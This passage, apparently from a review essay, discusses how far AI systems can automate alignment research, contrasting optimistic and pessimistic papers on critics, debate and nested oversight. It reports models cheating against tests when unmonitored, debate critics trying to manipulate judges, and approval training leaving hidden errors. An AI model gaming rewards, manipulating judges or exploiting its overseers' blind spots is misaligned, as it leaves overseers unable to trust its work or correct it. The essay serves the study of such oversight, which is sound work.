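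These monitors only supplemented a reward that came from running tests. In open-ended research, the critic's verdict may be the whole reward, so reducing its weight would leave the generator with little to learn from. The difficulty of research questions may add to the danger, since Wong and colleagues saw cheating in all of their unmonitored runs on the hardest set of problems but in only 60% on the easiest.

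### Optimists and pessimists

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives an optimistic view of what AI can contribute to safety research. Its automated researchers worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and were compared with 28 people experienced in technical AI safety. With a good enough measure, a critic only has to check whether the misbehaviour became rarer and doesn't have to follow the research. The paper acknowledges that its measures are only proxies for how models behave in use, and that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

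Brown-Cohen and Kenton are optimistic about judging such fuzzy work and think debate training has substantial promise. They acknowledge that the opposing critic in a debate tries to manipulate the judge, which doesn't inspire confidence.

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute are pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan, similar to nested oversight, in which each generation of models helps show that the next is safe. The hope is that a small capability gap at each stage will keep the task manageable. Their main worry applies even if no model is deceptive. Training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, produce more research than people can read carefully, and eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

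In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on this, because developers might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on a critic's approval alone, but it doesn't show how often critics will fail.

The two sides disagree more about how much of the necessary research can be measured than about the experiments. A weaker critic with good measurements may be enough if most of that research resembles the ten known failures. But if it depends on judging what the measurements mean, developers also need evidence that critics can make those judgments. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying this with problems that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and with finished research too recent for the models to have seen.
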